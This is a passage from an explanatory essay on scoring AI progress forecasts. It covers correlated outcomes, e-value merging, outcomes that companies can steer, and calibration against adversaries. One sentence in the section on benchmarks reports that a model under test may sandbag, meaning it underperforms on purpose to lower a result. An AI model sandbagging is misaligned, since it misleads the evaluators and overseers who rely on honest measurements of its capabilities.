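The figure of 0.2 for the tournament is only an illustration. The 38 questions covered bioweapons, energy and nuclear weapons as well as AI, so many pairs of questions may have had little in common. But the Forecasting Research Institute reports results on green technology that suggest a shared cause across subjects. The experts' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured from the air in 2024 was 0.60 million tonnes, the superforecasters' was 0.32, and the outcome was 0.01. The experts expected the cost of hydrogen from renewable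 electricity to fall to $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it was $7.50. Experts in both fields expected more progress than superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. The experts' four wins on AI may therefore be partly due to a general tendency among specialists to expect progress in their own field.

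### Ten forecasts of 10%, with dependence

In the last section, four of ten events forecast at 10% happened, and the exact binomial test gave a p-value of 0.013. We can allow for outcomes that move together by redoing the test as if there were fewer questions. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), which deals with the same problem in safety tests that use many similar prompts, calls this a first-order heuristic. The beta-binomial model is a more principled alternative.

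In this model all ten questions share one probability, which is itself uncertain. It follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, with parameters

α = *p*(1 − *r*)/*r* and β = (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)/*r*

where *p* is the forecast and *r* the correlation between any two outcomes. After *k* events in the first *m* questions, the chance that the next event happens is

(α + *k*) / (α + β + *m*)

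With *p* = 10% and *r* = 0.3, α is 0.233 and β is 2.1. The chance starts at 10% and rises to 37% if the first event happens. Working through all ten questions gives the probability of each possible total:

| Assumption | Chance of four or more events |
|---|---|
| Independent outcomes | 0.013 |
| Beta-binomial, *r* = 0.1 | 0.058 |
| Beta-binomial, *r* = 0.3 | 0.10 |
| Any dependence at all | at most 0.25 |

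A correlation of 0.08 is enough to raise the p-value to 0.05. Dependence also makes a run of "no" outcomes less informative. The chance that none of the ten events happens is 35% if they are independent and 64% if *r* = 0.3.

The last row requires no model. The expected number of events is one, so the probability of four or more cannot exceed a quarter, or those cases alone would raise the expected number above one. The probability reaches this limit if exactly four of the ten events, chosen at random, happen a quarter of the time and none happen otherwise. Each event then has a 10% chance, and the correlation between any two is only 0.26. The beta-binomial model with a slightly higher correlation gives 0.10 instead of 0.25, so the p-value depends on the form of the dependence as well as on *r*.

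### Merging the evidence from four results

For the four results on MATH, MMLU, QuALITY and the Olympiad, suppose again that somebody had fixed the thresholds in 2022. If the superforecasters' probabilities were right and the results independent, the chance of all four is

0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 = 0.000031

or about 1 in 32,000. At the other extreme is full dependence, where an Olympiad gold by July 2025 comes only in futures where the other three results happen too. The chance of all four is then the smallest of the four probabilities, 2.3%, or 1 in 43.

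Even 1 in 43 is below the usual 5% threshold, so a scorer who had planned to test whether all four would happen could reject the superforecasters' probabilities however dependent the outcomes are. Under full dependence, though, the rejection relies entirely on the Olympiad row, and the doubts raised earlier apply to both its figure and its result. Without that row, the limit is 7.2% and the scorer could no longer reject the probabilities.

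The experts' probabilities divided by the superforecasters' are 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7. Each ratio is the return on one of the sceptic's bets, so it is an e-value. Their product is the 65 from the last section, but a product of e-values is certain to be an e-value only if they are independent or sequential.

Multiplying returns across questions can fail badly when outcomes move together. For example, a forecaster correctly gives each of ten milestones a 10% chance, the sceptic says 30%, and the milestones always happen together. One time in ten, they all happen and the sceptic's dollar triples ten times, to $59,049. The sceptic's average return is therefore about $5,900, whereas a valid e-value would average at most $1. The sceptic also passes the $20 threshold 10% of the time, twice the permitted 5%.

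Smaller amounts of dependence compound if the scorer keeps multiplying. *Pooling Sequential Evidence Across Hypotheses* (2026) analyses bets that run side by side over many rounds. If the expected product of each round's multipliers is above 1, the expected running product grows exponentially with the number of rounds. If two milestones each quarter always have the same outcome, and the forecasts and bets are the same as before, the expected product is 1.44 per quarter and about 40 after ten quarters. If the dependence pushes the expected product below 1, the test is valid but conservative.

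Averaging avoids the problem, because the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values, however the outcomes are related. The sceptic splits the dollar into four stakes of 25 cents and never reinvests the winnings. For the four results, the average is

(2.3 + 3.5 + 2.2 + 3.7) / 4 = 2.9

Vovk and Wang prove that scorers cannot do better than the average without knowing something about the dependence. If a rule treats the e-values alike and is valid under every dependence, any result it gives above 1 is no higher than their average. *The only admissible way of merging e-values* (Wang, 2024) extends this to rules that treat the e-values differently. The only such rules that cannot be improved on are weighted averages, and the scorer has to fix the weights before seeing the results.

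Vovk and Wang reproduce the statistician Harold Jeffreys's scale for judging such numbers, on which 65 is very strong evidence and 2.9 is "not worth more than a bare mention". Both numbers come from the same eight percentages and differ only because the scorer assumes something different about dependence.

An average can't exceed the largest e-value in it. A sceptic who bets against a 10% forecast can end up with at most ten times the stake, so on questions forecast at 10% the average can never reach 20, the threshold for rejecting at the 5% level, even if a thousand events all happen. No other test that allows for every dependence could reject at that level either, because if the forecasts are right and the events always occur together, all thousand happen 10% of the time.

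### Grouping and resampling

A scorer who assumes that some questions are independent can get a higher combined e-value than the plain average. The simplest method is to group questions by cause, average the e-values within each group, and multiply the averages. This is valid under any dependence within groups, as long as the groups are independent of each other. Putting the two mathematics contests in one group and the two tests of reading and knowledge in the other gives 3.0 × 2.8 = 8.5. Leaving the Olympiad on its own and grouping the other three gives 9.9. The choice of grouping makes little difference here, but the assumption that the groups are independent matters, and it is doubtful because GPT-4 held the records on both MATH and MMLU in 2023.

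For average scores, the scorer can give related questions less weight. Metaculus' *Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking* proposes that each question in a group of *N* logically related ones should get a weight of

log₂(*N* + 1) / (*N* + 1)

Three related questions then count as 1.5 in total, six as 2.4, and 64 as about six. Under the formula for the effective number, these totals imply a correlation of 0.5 in a group of three but only 0.16 in a group of 64. The rule is a reasonable convention, but it does not correspond to any single estimate of *r*. Metaculus acknowledges that people will disagree about the weights and planned to set them when questions launch.

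The weights can matter a lot. On a leaderboard of bots from September 2024, one of Metaculus's own bots rose from 13th to 6th after weighting, largely because three bad forecasts about geomagnetic storms counted as one and a half. Another bot fell from 18th to 36th, though it had answered over 100 questions. In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), grouping lowered the estimated pace of AI progress from 75–84% of the pace predicted in the scenario *AI 2027* to 58–66%, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power.

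Scorers can instead leave the average alone and correct its standard error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors for AI tests with several questions about the same passage. The scorer adds up the questions' deviations from the overall average within each group, squares each group's total, adds the squares, takes the square root and divides by the number of questions. If deviations within a group are unrelated, they tend to cancel, and the result is close to the ordinary standard error. If they are identical, each group counts as one observation.

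This correction needs many groups. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, cites a guideline of about 50 from the econometricians Cameron and Miller, and notes that with 11 to 20 groups, a test at the 5% level rejects a true null hypothesis 8–12% of the time. If all the questions are in one group, the deviations add up to zero, so the formula gives a standard error of zero even though the scorer has the least information in this case.

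Resampling whole groups has the same weakness. The scorer repeatedly draws groups at random, with replacement, keeps all the questions in each group drawn, and sees how much the average varies. With two groups, only three results are possible. In the tournament table the experts won every row, so they would win every resample. Metaculus found that resampling becomes unreliable with fewer than about ten scores. For one bot with five scores, resampling gave a 95% interval from −4 to 10, while a t-test gave one from −115 to 130.

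### A one-factor model

With too few groups to estimate the dependence, a scorer can write down a model of it. In a one-factor model, each result depends on a hidden quantity

√*c* × *F* + √(1 − *c*) × own noise

where *F* is a factor shared by all the questions, such as the general pace of AI progress, and *c* is the correlation between any two of the hidden quantities. *F* and the noise terms follow independent standard normal distributions. A result happens if its hidden quantity passes a threshold, which the scorer sets so that the overall probability equals the forecast. Here is the chance of all four results for several values of *c*, using each group's own probabilities:

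| Hidden correlation *c* | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 500 | 65 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 235 | 1 in 33 | 7 |
| 1 | 1 in 43 | 1 in 12 | 3.7 |

Hidden correlations are larger than the correlations they produce between outcomes. If the hidden correlation *c* is 0.5, two events that each have a 10% chance have an outcome correlation of about 0.25.

A single factor is a fair first approximation for AI tests. Epoch AI notes that scores on the five benchmarks in the 2025 survey are quite correlated and suggests that they may reflect one underlying capability. OpenAI's o3 alone raised the record from 55% to 72% on a test of fixing software bugs and from 2% to 24% on a very hard mathematics test. A single factor is less suitable for a list that mixes benchmarks with company revenue and public opinion. A scorer would need more factors for such a list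 and would have even less data to estimate them.

The table also uses the same correlation for both groups, but nobody asked either group what correlation it had in mind. The superforecasters may have thought the four results would come together or not at all, while the experts thought them independent. In that case the superforecasters gave the full set a 1 in 43 chance and the experts gave it 1 in 500, so the evidence would favour the superforecasters by 11 to 1, with every published percentage unchanged.

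### Asking for joint forecasts

A scorer can avoid guessing by asking forecasters for joint probabilities. Ten yes/no questions have 1,024 possible combinations of answers, which is too many to ask for, but shorter versions capture most of what matters. For example, the scorer can ask for the probability of each possible number of milestones reached, from zero to ten, and apply the log score to the probability given to the actual number. The forecaster who gives fast progress a 20% chance would give four or more milestones a 13% chance, so four would be only a mild surprise.

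Another is to ask for conditional forecasts: the probability of the first milestone, then the probability of the second if the first happens and if it does not. For someone who gives each milestone 10%, a 40% chance of the second given the first means a 4% chance of both, and an outcome correlation of

(0.04 − 0.1²) / (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.33

After the first question resolves, the scorer uses the answer that matches its outcome and ignores the other. Forecasters don't know in advance which answer will count, so they do best by reporting both honestly. The log scores for the two questions add up to the log of the probability the forecaster gave to both outcomes occurring.

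Conditional forecasts also restore the sequential condition without any updating, because the forecaster has already given the second probability for each outcome of the first question. The sceptic's multipliers are then fair, and the scorer can multiply them. At the end of the contest, the scorer doesn't have to take the questions in the order they resolved, since Vovk and Wang show that e-values need only be sequential in some order. With more than three or four questions there are too many branches to manage, so a scorer might instead condition every question on one early result, such as whether the best score on a named benchmark passes a certain level within a year.

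Conditional forecasts about AI are rare. In one project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk from AI. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. The two groups looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their long-run estimates the most. A forecaster who states such a change in advance is making a conditional forecast, but scorers can't check the long-run part for decades. Forecasts that link one benchmark in 2027 to another in 2028 would be ready to score much sooner.

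A scorer who writes the question list can also choose questions with fewer causes in common. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) aimed for variety in 1,499 machine-written questions, partly because correlation reduces statistical power. Within each topic, a language model compared pairs of questions and rated 70% of the pairs completely different. This helps find duplicates, but differently worded questions can still have related outcomes. Their set had 121 questions on diplomacy over the war in Gaza, and a single ceasefire could have settled many of them.

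### Estimating the correlation, or reporting a range

One set of outcomes gives almost no information about *r*. If four of ten events forecast at 10% happen, the forecasts may have been too low, or they may have been right in a period when the shared factor was high. The usual estimate of *r* multiplies the standardised surprises on each pair of questions and averages the products. For the superforecasters' four probabilities, this gives 13.6, though a correlation cannot exceed 1.

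Repeated rounds can separate the two explanations, but only over many years. Suppose that every year a forecaster gives each of ten new milestones a 10% chance. If the forecasts are right and the outcomes are independent, the yearly number of events has a variance of 0.9. With *r* = 0.3 the variance is 3.3, because events cluster in some years and most years have none. Five years provide only five draws of the shared factor, which is far too few to measure a variance well.

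Old benchmark records offer more data. For each past year, a scorer can extrapolate the trend on every benchmark, as in the baselines described earlier, and measure how strongly that year's misses are correlated. The scorer uses misses rather than raw scores because two benchmarks can rise together for years exactly as predicted. In the 2025 survey, the final record was 20 percentage points above the median forecast on a cybersecurity test and 13 above it on a computer-use test, but 7 below it on a test of fixing software bugs. The forecasts were close on the other two benchmarks. Although scores on the five tests are correlated, the misses didn't all go in the same direction, which suggests that *r* was well below 1 that year.

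If none of this produces a usable estimate, the scorer should report results for a range of correlations, which they must choose before seeing the outcomes. *An E-value Reanalysis of DESI's Dynamical Dark Energy Signal* (2026) follows this rule for a galaxy survey whose later data releases reuse earlier observations. It sets out a family of possible dependence models, forbids narrowing it afterwards, and takes the worst case, which is the smallest e-value in the family. A scorer who had chosen the three factor models above would therefore report 3.7 for the experts.

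Reporting the correlation at which the verdict changes also helps, because readers can then judge whether the true correlation is likely to be higher. This threshold is about 0.08 for the ten forecasts of 10%. A scorer with no basis for choosing a range can still report the two extremes. For the tournament results, these are 65 if the outcomes are independent and 2.9 if they may depend on each other in any way.

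## When someone can steer the outcome

Shared causes can distort a forecasting record even if nobody intends it. On many AI questions, a company also has a stake in the answer and some control over it, and sometimes the company has some control over what the question's terms mean.

### Indifferent, steered and reactive outcomes

Whether it rains in Niamey doesn't depend on the forecast or on what anyone wants. Nobody can steer an outcome like this, so a scorer can compare the forecast with it directly.

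A steered outcome is one that someone with an interest in it can bring about, prevent, hide or redefine. People usually steer outcomes for reasons unrelated to the forecast. For example, a company trains its models to fix software bugs because customers pay for that, and the record score on a benchmark rises as a result. Proper scores still reward honest forecasts in this case, because the forecast doesn't affect the outcome and the forecaster can treat the company's plans as another source of uncertainty. But the score mixes the forecaster's knowledge of the technology with knowledge of the company.

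Other outcomes depend on the forecast itself. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call such forecasts performative. In their example, a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Proper scores can reward dishonesty when someone can steer the outcome. Suppose a famous forecaster publishes a probability *q* that a company will reach a milestone this year, and a high figure attracts money and staff to the attempt. Let the true chance be 0.6 + 0.2*q*, a version of a coin-flip example from Perdomo and colleagues.

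| Published forecast | Resulting chance | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| 83% | 77% | 0.183 |
| 90% | 78% | 0.186 |

Only the 75% forecast matches the chance it produces, but the 83% forecast gets the best expected score. Exaggerating makes the forecast slightly less accurate, but it also makes the outcome more predictable, which improves the expected score by more than the lost accuracy reduces it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, distinguish these two ways to predict well as learning and steering.

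Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that when a forecast can influence the outcome, the report with the best expected score usually differs from what the forecaster believes after publishing it. For yes/no questions where the forecast's influence is limited, they can design scores that make this gap as small as they like, but they prove that this is impossible with more than two outcomes. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, instead lets the user of a forecast audit the forecaster and penalize them if they fail.

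An accurate public forecast may not exist when publishing it changes the outcome. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain a result from the 1950s that guarantees one if the outcome responds continuously to the forecast. But suppose a risky release has an 80% chance of causing an accident, and the company will postpone it if the published chance exceeds 50%, which would cut the true chance to 10%. Any forecast up to 50% is then too low, and any higher forecast is too high. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that calibration is always achievable over many forecasts, but warns that calibrated predictions are not always desirable.

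One forecast among hundreds in a survey is unlikely to change a company's plans. A forecast by the company itself might, and so might one that a regulator uses as a trigger for action. For most published AI forecasts, the larger concern is that someone will steer the outcome for reasons unrelated to the forecast.

### Benchmarks, announcements and inside knowledge

The most ordinary kind of steering is training models for a particular test. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, was one of the five benchmarks in the 2025 survey on AI progress. Epoch AI reports that many labs optimise their models specifically for it, and that some people's job is to raise the score. This effort legitimately counts towards the best score, but it makes the score a weaker indicator of general programming ability.

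OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath, the survey's very hard mathematics test, and has its problems and solutions, except for 50 held-out questions (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). OpenAI's o3 model scored about 25% in the company's own tests, while the highest score in Epoch AI's tests was 18.7%. A question about whether o3 would pass 20% could therefore have resolved either way, depending on whose result counted. Neither OpenAI's access nor the gap between the scores proves that it trained on the problems.

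Companies also choose which results to publish. OpenAI reported 71.7% for o3 on SWE-bench Verified before the model's release. Binksmith and colleagues refused to count it because, by their account, it used the best of five attempts at each problem, and software engineers rarely have the hidden tests needed to identify which attempt worked. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, the final record of 1.13 came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks. Epoch AI thinks it plausible that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 would have scored higher if tested. The best published score is therefore a lower bound on what AI can do.

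The timing of an announcement can decide how a question resolves, even if the developer has no forecast in mind. OpenAI announced o3's FrontierMath result in late December 2024. A question about passing 20% by the end of 2024 would have resolved yes, but would have resolved no if OpenAI had made the announcement two weeks later.

Employees can profit from this kind of information before it becomes public. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, quoting Wired, reports that OpenAI dismissed an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets, where people bet on future events. WCBI's *Google employee charged with using confidential search data to make $1.2 million* reports that US prosecutors charged a Google engineer with making over $1.2 million on Polymarket from unpublished data about the year's most popular searches. According to the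 complaint, the engineer placed new bets as the internal rankings changed between October and December 2025.

Market prices may reflect inside information, so a scorer who uses them as a baseline may be comparing forecasters with insiders. Insider trading becomes steering if the trader can also affect the result. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (2014) models this case, using the example of a congressional staffer who knows more than the public about a coming vote and can influence it. An engineer who can delay a model's release is in much the same position.

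The model being tested can also lower a result by intentionally underperforming, which is known as sandbagging. OpenAI's safety policy announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), lists sandbagging as a risk for further research.

### The questions on OpenAI's risk levels

The 2025 survey contains the clearest case of a company redefining an outcome. Under its original Preparedness Framework, a policy for handling dangerous capabilities, OpenAI graded models as low, medium, high or critical in four risk areas. The survey asked whether OpenAI would report a higher level in each area by the end of 2025.

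| Risk area | Change in question | Median forecast | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | low to medium | 60% | yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | medium to high | 30% | yes |
| Persuasion | medium to high | 40% | void |
| Model autonomy | low to medium | 65% | yes |

On 15 April 2025 OpenAI replaced the framework with a new version, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). It covers only severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI removed persuasion because it did not fit the criteria. It also dropped the low and medium levels, which it said had played no operational role. It moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list for further research and divided model autonomy into three parts.

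The cybersecurity and autonomy questions had already resolved yes, because OpenAI's Deep Research and o3-mini had reached "medium" under the old rules. If those models had come out after the change, the levels in the questions would no longer have existed. In May, Binksmith and colleagues announced that the other two questions would resolve as ambiguous, but the one on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks ultimately resolved yes. According to Epoch AI, this was because GPT-5.2 seems to have met the old condition of giving meaningful help to people with only basic training.

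That one ruling determines whether the median forecasts beat always saying 50%, which scores 0.25. With both disputed questions void, their average Brier score is 0.14, which is far better. Counting the yes raises it to 0.26, which is slightly worse. If the persuasion question had also resolved, the average would be 0.23 for a no and 0.28 for a yes.

Fortune (2025) reported that some critics singled out the removal of persuasion from OpenAI's framework. These questions were partly about OpenAI's conduct, whatever its motives. Under the new framework, OpenAI must have strong safeguards before it releases a model rated "high", so that rating is burdensome. An internal group decides the rating, partly by what the framework calls "holistic judgment".

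The possibility of a void ruling also changes the best forecast. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of reaching "high" on persuasion. If it is going to, the company has a 50% chance of dropping the category first, and otherwise a 10% chance. Only the cases where the category survives count, so the forecast with the best expected score is

(0.4 × 0.5) / (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.9) = 27%

A forecaster who honestly answers 40% to the question as written can expect a worse score than one who works out when the organisers will void it. The organisers could avoid this by adding "category removed or redefined" as a third answer and scoring all three.

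### Guards

Organisers can block some kinds of steering before the contest starts, for example by choosing a resolver with no connection to the company or the forecasters. Lifland, who made the rulings in the 2025 survey, works at the AI Futures Project, which reports that two of his colleagues there, Jonas Vollmer and Thomas Larsen, came 10th and 16th of 413. A resolver from another organisation would remove any doubt about favouritism, though these results are not evidence of it. For the same reason, benchmark questions are better resolved with scores from an outside tester than with the developer's own.

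Another guard is a fixed test protocol that specifies the test version, number of attempts, permitted tools, budget and who runs it. Binksmith and colleagues accepted only single attempts on SWE-bench Verified and tied the Cybench question to the 40 cybersecurity tasks published in August 2024, in case the test's owners changed them later. OSWorld, the survey's computer-use test, shows why fixing the version matters. Its owners changed most of the tasks in July 2025 and later updated another 10% of the instructions. About a tenth of the tasks also depend on live web data. The record rose from 24.5% to 72.6% over the survey period, but the two scores come from substantially different tests.

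Sealing forecasts until resolution stops other people from reacting to them in ways that change the outcome. Forecasters can give their answers to a trusted third party, or publish a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text behind it. They should add a long random string to the text before hashing it, because otherwise anyone could find the forecast by trying every percentage from 0 to 100. But nobody can use a sealed forecast to prepare for the event. Sealing also doesn't stop people from steering outcomes for commercial reasons or forecasting with inside knowledge, so contests need a separate rule requiring employees of AI companies to stay out or declare their position.

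Finally, questions need substitute sources. Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, a prediction market on an Epoch AI measure, uses the latest official scores if Epoch AI revises its method. If the meaning of the scores changes, the resolver may adjust them or declare the result ambiguous. This is better than no rule, but it leaves the hardest decision until the resolver can see the answer. A ranked list of sources would leave less discretion. For the persuasion question, the list could have started with OpenAI's own rating, followed by a named outside evaluator's, and then a panel applying the December 2024 wording.

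A substitute can also correct for changes that have nothing to do with AI. The 2025 survey asked for the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. When xAI bought the social network X, it gained revenue from outside AI, so the organisers decided to estimate xAI's AI-related revenue instead.

### Flipping the suspect outcomes

Safeguards will not catch every case of steering, so the scorer should check how much the results depend on outcomes that someone could have steered. A forecast of 10% gets a Brier score of 0.01 if the event does not happen and 0.81 if it does. On a set of 20 questions, changing that one outcome from "no" to "yes" raises the average score by 0.04, twice the gap in score between the machine learning researchers in Levermore's study and the base rate.

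Changing an outcome from no to yes adds 1 − 2*p* to the Brier score of a forecast *p*, and changing it from yes to no subtracts the same amount. If two forecasters said *p* and *q*, either change shifts the gap between their average scores by 2 × |*p* − *q*| divided by the number of questions, so a suspect outcome affects the comparison only if their forecasts differed.

Suppose Erin has an average Brier score of 0.15 on 20 questions and Farid has 0.19, so she leads by 0.04. Before the results came in, the scorer marked four questions as open to steering:

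| Suspect question | Erin | Farid | Outcome | Change in Erin's lead if flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 40% | no | −0.03 |
| 2 | 80% | 60% | yes | −0.02 |
| 3 | 30% | 20% | no | +0.01 |
| 4 | 70% | 70% | no | 0 |

The scorer then reports the lowest and highest scores that can result from flipping *k* or fewer of these outcomes. Because the changes add up, the scorer doesn't need to search through combinations. For the worst case, the scorer adds the *k* most damaging changes, leaving out any that would improve the score.

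| Flips allowed | Erin's score | Farid's score | Erin's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| up to one | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.17 to 0.22 | 0.01 to 0.05 |
| up to two | 0.13 to 0.22 | 0.17 to 0.23 | −0.01 to 0.05 |

Erin stays ahead of Farid after any single flip, but not after every pair of flips. The last column is the right one for comparing them. Their individual ranges overlap when one flip is allowed, but only because the flip can be different for each person.

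On the four results from the 2022 tournament, the domain experts led by 0.24. If AI had missed Olympiad gold, they would still have led by 0.21, because both groups gave gold a low probability. Reversing any two of the results would leave the experts ahead, but reversing some sets of three would not, so dependence between the results is a more serious problem for this comparison than a single steered outcome.

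The log score needs more care because flipping an outcome changes it by the size of the forecast's log odds, which is 2.2 for a 10% forecast and 4.6 for a 1% forecast. A single suspect outcome on an unlikely event can therefore decide a contest. For numeric questions, the scorer can recompute the results with each defensible measurement, such as the 18.7% and 25% scores for o3 on FrontierMath.

The range doesn't show how likely the flips are. A small *k* is reasonable for ordinary steering, as long as the scorer chooses both *k* and the list of suspect questions in advance. If an opponent could choose every outcome, the scorer would need a different kind of guarantee.

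### Why forecasters should price steering in

There is a good case for leaving the main scores unchanged and publishing the flipped range beside them, because much of the steering on AI questions is mild and visible in advance. Some forecasters in the 2025 survey predicted fast progress on SWE-bench Verified because labs were optimising for it, and the median forecast still turned out too high. Even the change to the risk categories came with some warning, since OpenAI's original *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* contains the words "living document".

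Forecasters can also expect too much steering. The published record on Cybench finished 20 percentage points above the median forecast. Many respondents had thought labs would avoid reporting high scores because these would attract scrutiny. Epoch AI suspects that the same mistake explains a small part of the low forecast for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. On a question about published results, misjudging what companies will report should count against a forecaster.

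This argument is weaker for a sudden decision that only insiders could have foreseen, and it fails completely for a voided question, where a forecaster who predicted the removal of the category gets no credit. A single score also combines judgement about the technology with judgement about the company. Suppose one person thinks a model has a 40% chance of meeting the criteria for "high" risk, and a 75% chance of being reported as "high" if it does. Another puts these at 60% and 50%. Both forecast a 30% chance that the company will report "high", so they get the same score whatever happens. The scorer can distinguish them by asking for both probabilities and having an independent panel decide whether the model meets the criteria. If it does and the company reports it, the second forecaster scores better on the technology and the first scores better on the company.

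## What can be guaranteed when an adversary picks the outcomes

Forecasters can guarantee a degree of calibration even if an opponent could have chosen every outcome, in which case flipping a few suspect outcomes doesn't help a scorer. Since the 1980s, mathematicians have studied how much calibration a forecaster can guarantee whatever happens, even with no knowledge of the subject. Their results hold without assumptions about independence, trends or companies' motives, but they require questions to arrive and resolve in a particular order.

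### The rules of the game

A forecaster and an adversary play *T* rounds, with one yes/no question in each. Every round has three steps:

1. The forecaster chooses a probability, possibly at random.
2. The adversary decides whether the event happens, without seeing that probability.
3. Both choices become public, and the next round begins.

The adversary remembers every earlier round and knows the forecaster's method. It sees everything "except the randomization" (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022, *Faster online calibration without randomization*), so a forecaster who tosses a coin can keep the result secret until the outcome is fixed.

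After the last round, the scorer groups the questions by stated probability. If the forecaster said *p* on *n*(*p*) questions and *m*(*p*) of those events happened, then

Calibration error = Σ |*m*(*p*) − *p* × *n*(*p*)|

where the sum runs over every probability used. The unit is events. Someone who said 30% ten times and saw five events has a gap of 2. If they also said 80% ten times and saw seven events, the gap there is 1, and the total is 3. Dividing by the 20 questions gives an average of 0.15. This measure has no bins, so 30% and 31% count as separate groups.

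Always forecasting 50% is a useful benchmark. The adversary's best reply is to make every event happen, or none, which gives an error of *T*/2 on *T* questions, or 10 on 20 questions.

### Why a predictable forecaster fails

In 1982 Philip Dawid proved that forecasters who update their beliefs by the rules of probability must be certain that they will be calibrated in the long run. He doubted that any of them could be calibrated on every possible sequence of outcomes. Oakes (1985) proved in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that none can. In his proof, the probability of rain depends on the forecast and differs from it. For example, after a forecast of 30%, it rains 80% of the time.

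Belot's *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* describes an even simpler strategy for nature, in which it snows exactly when the forecast is below 50%. Every forecast then differs from the outcome (1 for snow, 0 for no snow) by at least 0.5. Errors at the same stated probability all go in the same direction, so they don't cancel, and the calibration error is at least *T*/2. No method without randomness can therefore guarantee a lower calibration error than always saying 50%.

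Belot also proves that the sequences on which a given method fails are typical in a topological sense, although a forecaster who follows the rules of probability gives them a total probability of zero.

### How randomising helps

Foster and Vohra's *Asymptotic Calibration* showed that a forecaster who randomises can become calibrated against every adversary. *Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) reports that they wrote up the result in 1991 but did not get it published until 1998, after several journals rejected it, saying it "cannot be true".

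An example from Qiao and Valiant (2020), in *Stronger Calibration Lower Bounds via Sidestepping*, shows how a coin toss can help. Suppose events given 40% have happened too rarely so far, events given 60% have happened too often, and each gap is at least one event. The forecaster tosses a coin to decide between 40% and 60%. The calibration error then changes as follows:

| | Forecaster says 40% | Forecaster says 60% | Average |
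|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | −0.6 | +0.4 | −0.1 |
| Event does not happen | +0.4 | −0.6 | −0.1 |

The error falls by 0.1 on average whatever the adversary does. If the adversary could see the coin, they would always choose the outcome that adds 0.4.

### Hart's proof and the T^(2/3) rate

Hart's proof, found in 1995, uses the minimax theorem. In a game with finitely many strategies, where both players may randomise, this theorem implies that a player can guarantee the same result whether they move first or reply to the other's announced strategy. If the adversary announces a strategy first, the forecaster can work out the true probability of each event given everything so far, and can easily be calibrated by reporting it. By the theorem, the forecaster has a random strategy that does just as well without the announcement.

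To keep the game finite, the forecaster rounds each probability to one of *N* evenly spaced values. With *N* = 4, these are 12.5%, 37.5%, 62.5% and 87.5%. Two kinds of error remain:

- Rounding moves each forecast by at most 1/(2*N*), which adds up to at most *T*/(2*N*).
- Luck makes the number of events in a group of *n* questions differ from its expected value by at most ½√*n* on average. The total over *N* groups is largest when they are equal in size, and is then *N* × ½√(*T*/*N*) = ½√(*NT*).

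The expected calibration error is therefore at most

*T*/(2*N*) + ½√(*NT*)

Using more values reduces rounding but makes the groups smaller, so luck matters more. The two terms are equal when *N* is the cube root of *T*, and they then add up to *T*^(2/3). Hart states that *N*³ questions are enough for an average error of 1/*N*, which means 1,000 questions for an average of 0.1 and 8,000 for 0.05. On 20 questions, *N* = 4 gives 2.5 + 4.5 = 7.0, which is better than the 10 from always saying 50%.

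Hart's argument proves that a strategy exists without constructing it. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) gives a similar proof, and other researchers have since found explicit methods with the same rate.

### Forecasters who repair their record

If an adversary tries to force a large error by dividing the questions into *T*^(1/3) blocks and giving events a different probability in each block, a forecaster who reports the true probabilities gets an error on the order of *T*^(2/3). Qiao and Valiant point out that the forecaster could reduce the error to about √*T* by instead stating the overall average on every question.

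Forecasters can also use easy questions to cover up earlier errors. For example, a forecaster might face 20 coin tosses, then 20 certain events and 20 impossible ones. They say 50% for heads on each toss, but only seven come up heads, three fewer than expected. They then say 50% for six of the certain events. All six happen, three more than the forecasts imply, which cancels the shortfall. If they answer the rest correctly, their final calibration error is zero. Calibration error alone can therefore reward deliberately wrong forecasts. The Brier score would add a penalty of 0.25 for each of those six.

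For many years the best lower bound on calibration error came from fair coin tosses. A forecaster who says 50% for each of *T* tosses has an expected total error of about 0.4√*T*. Qiao and Valiant were the first to prove a lower bound that grows faster, at the rate *T*^0.528. Their proof gives the adversary two ways to stop the forecaster from offsetting earlier errors with later forecasts.

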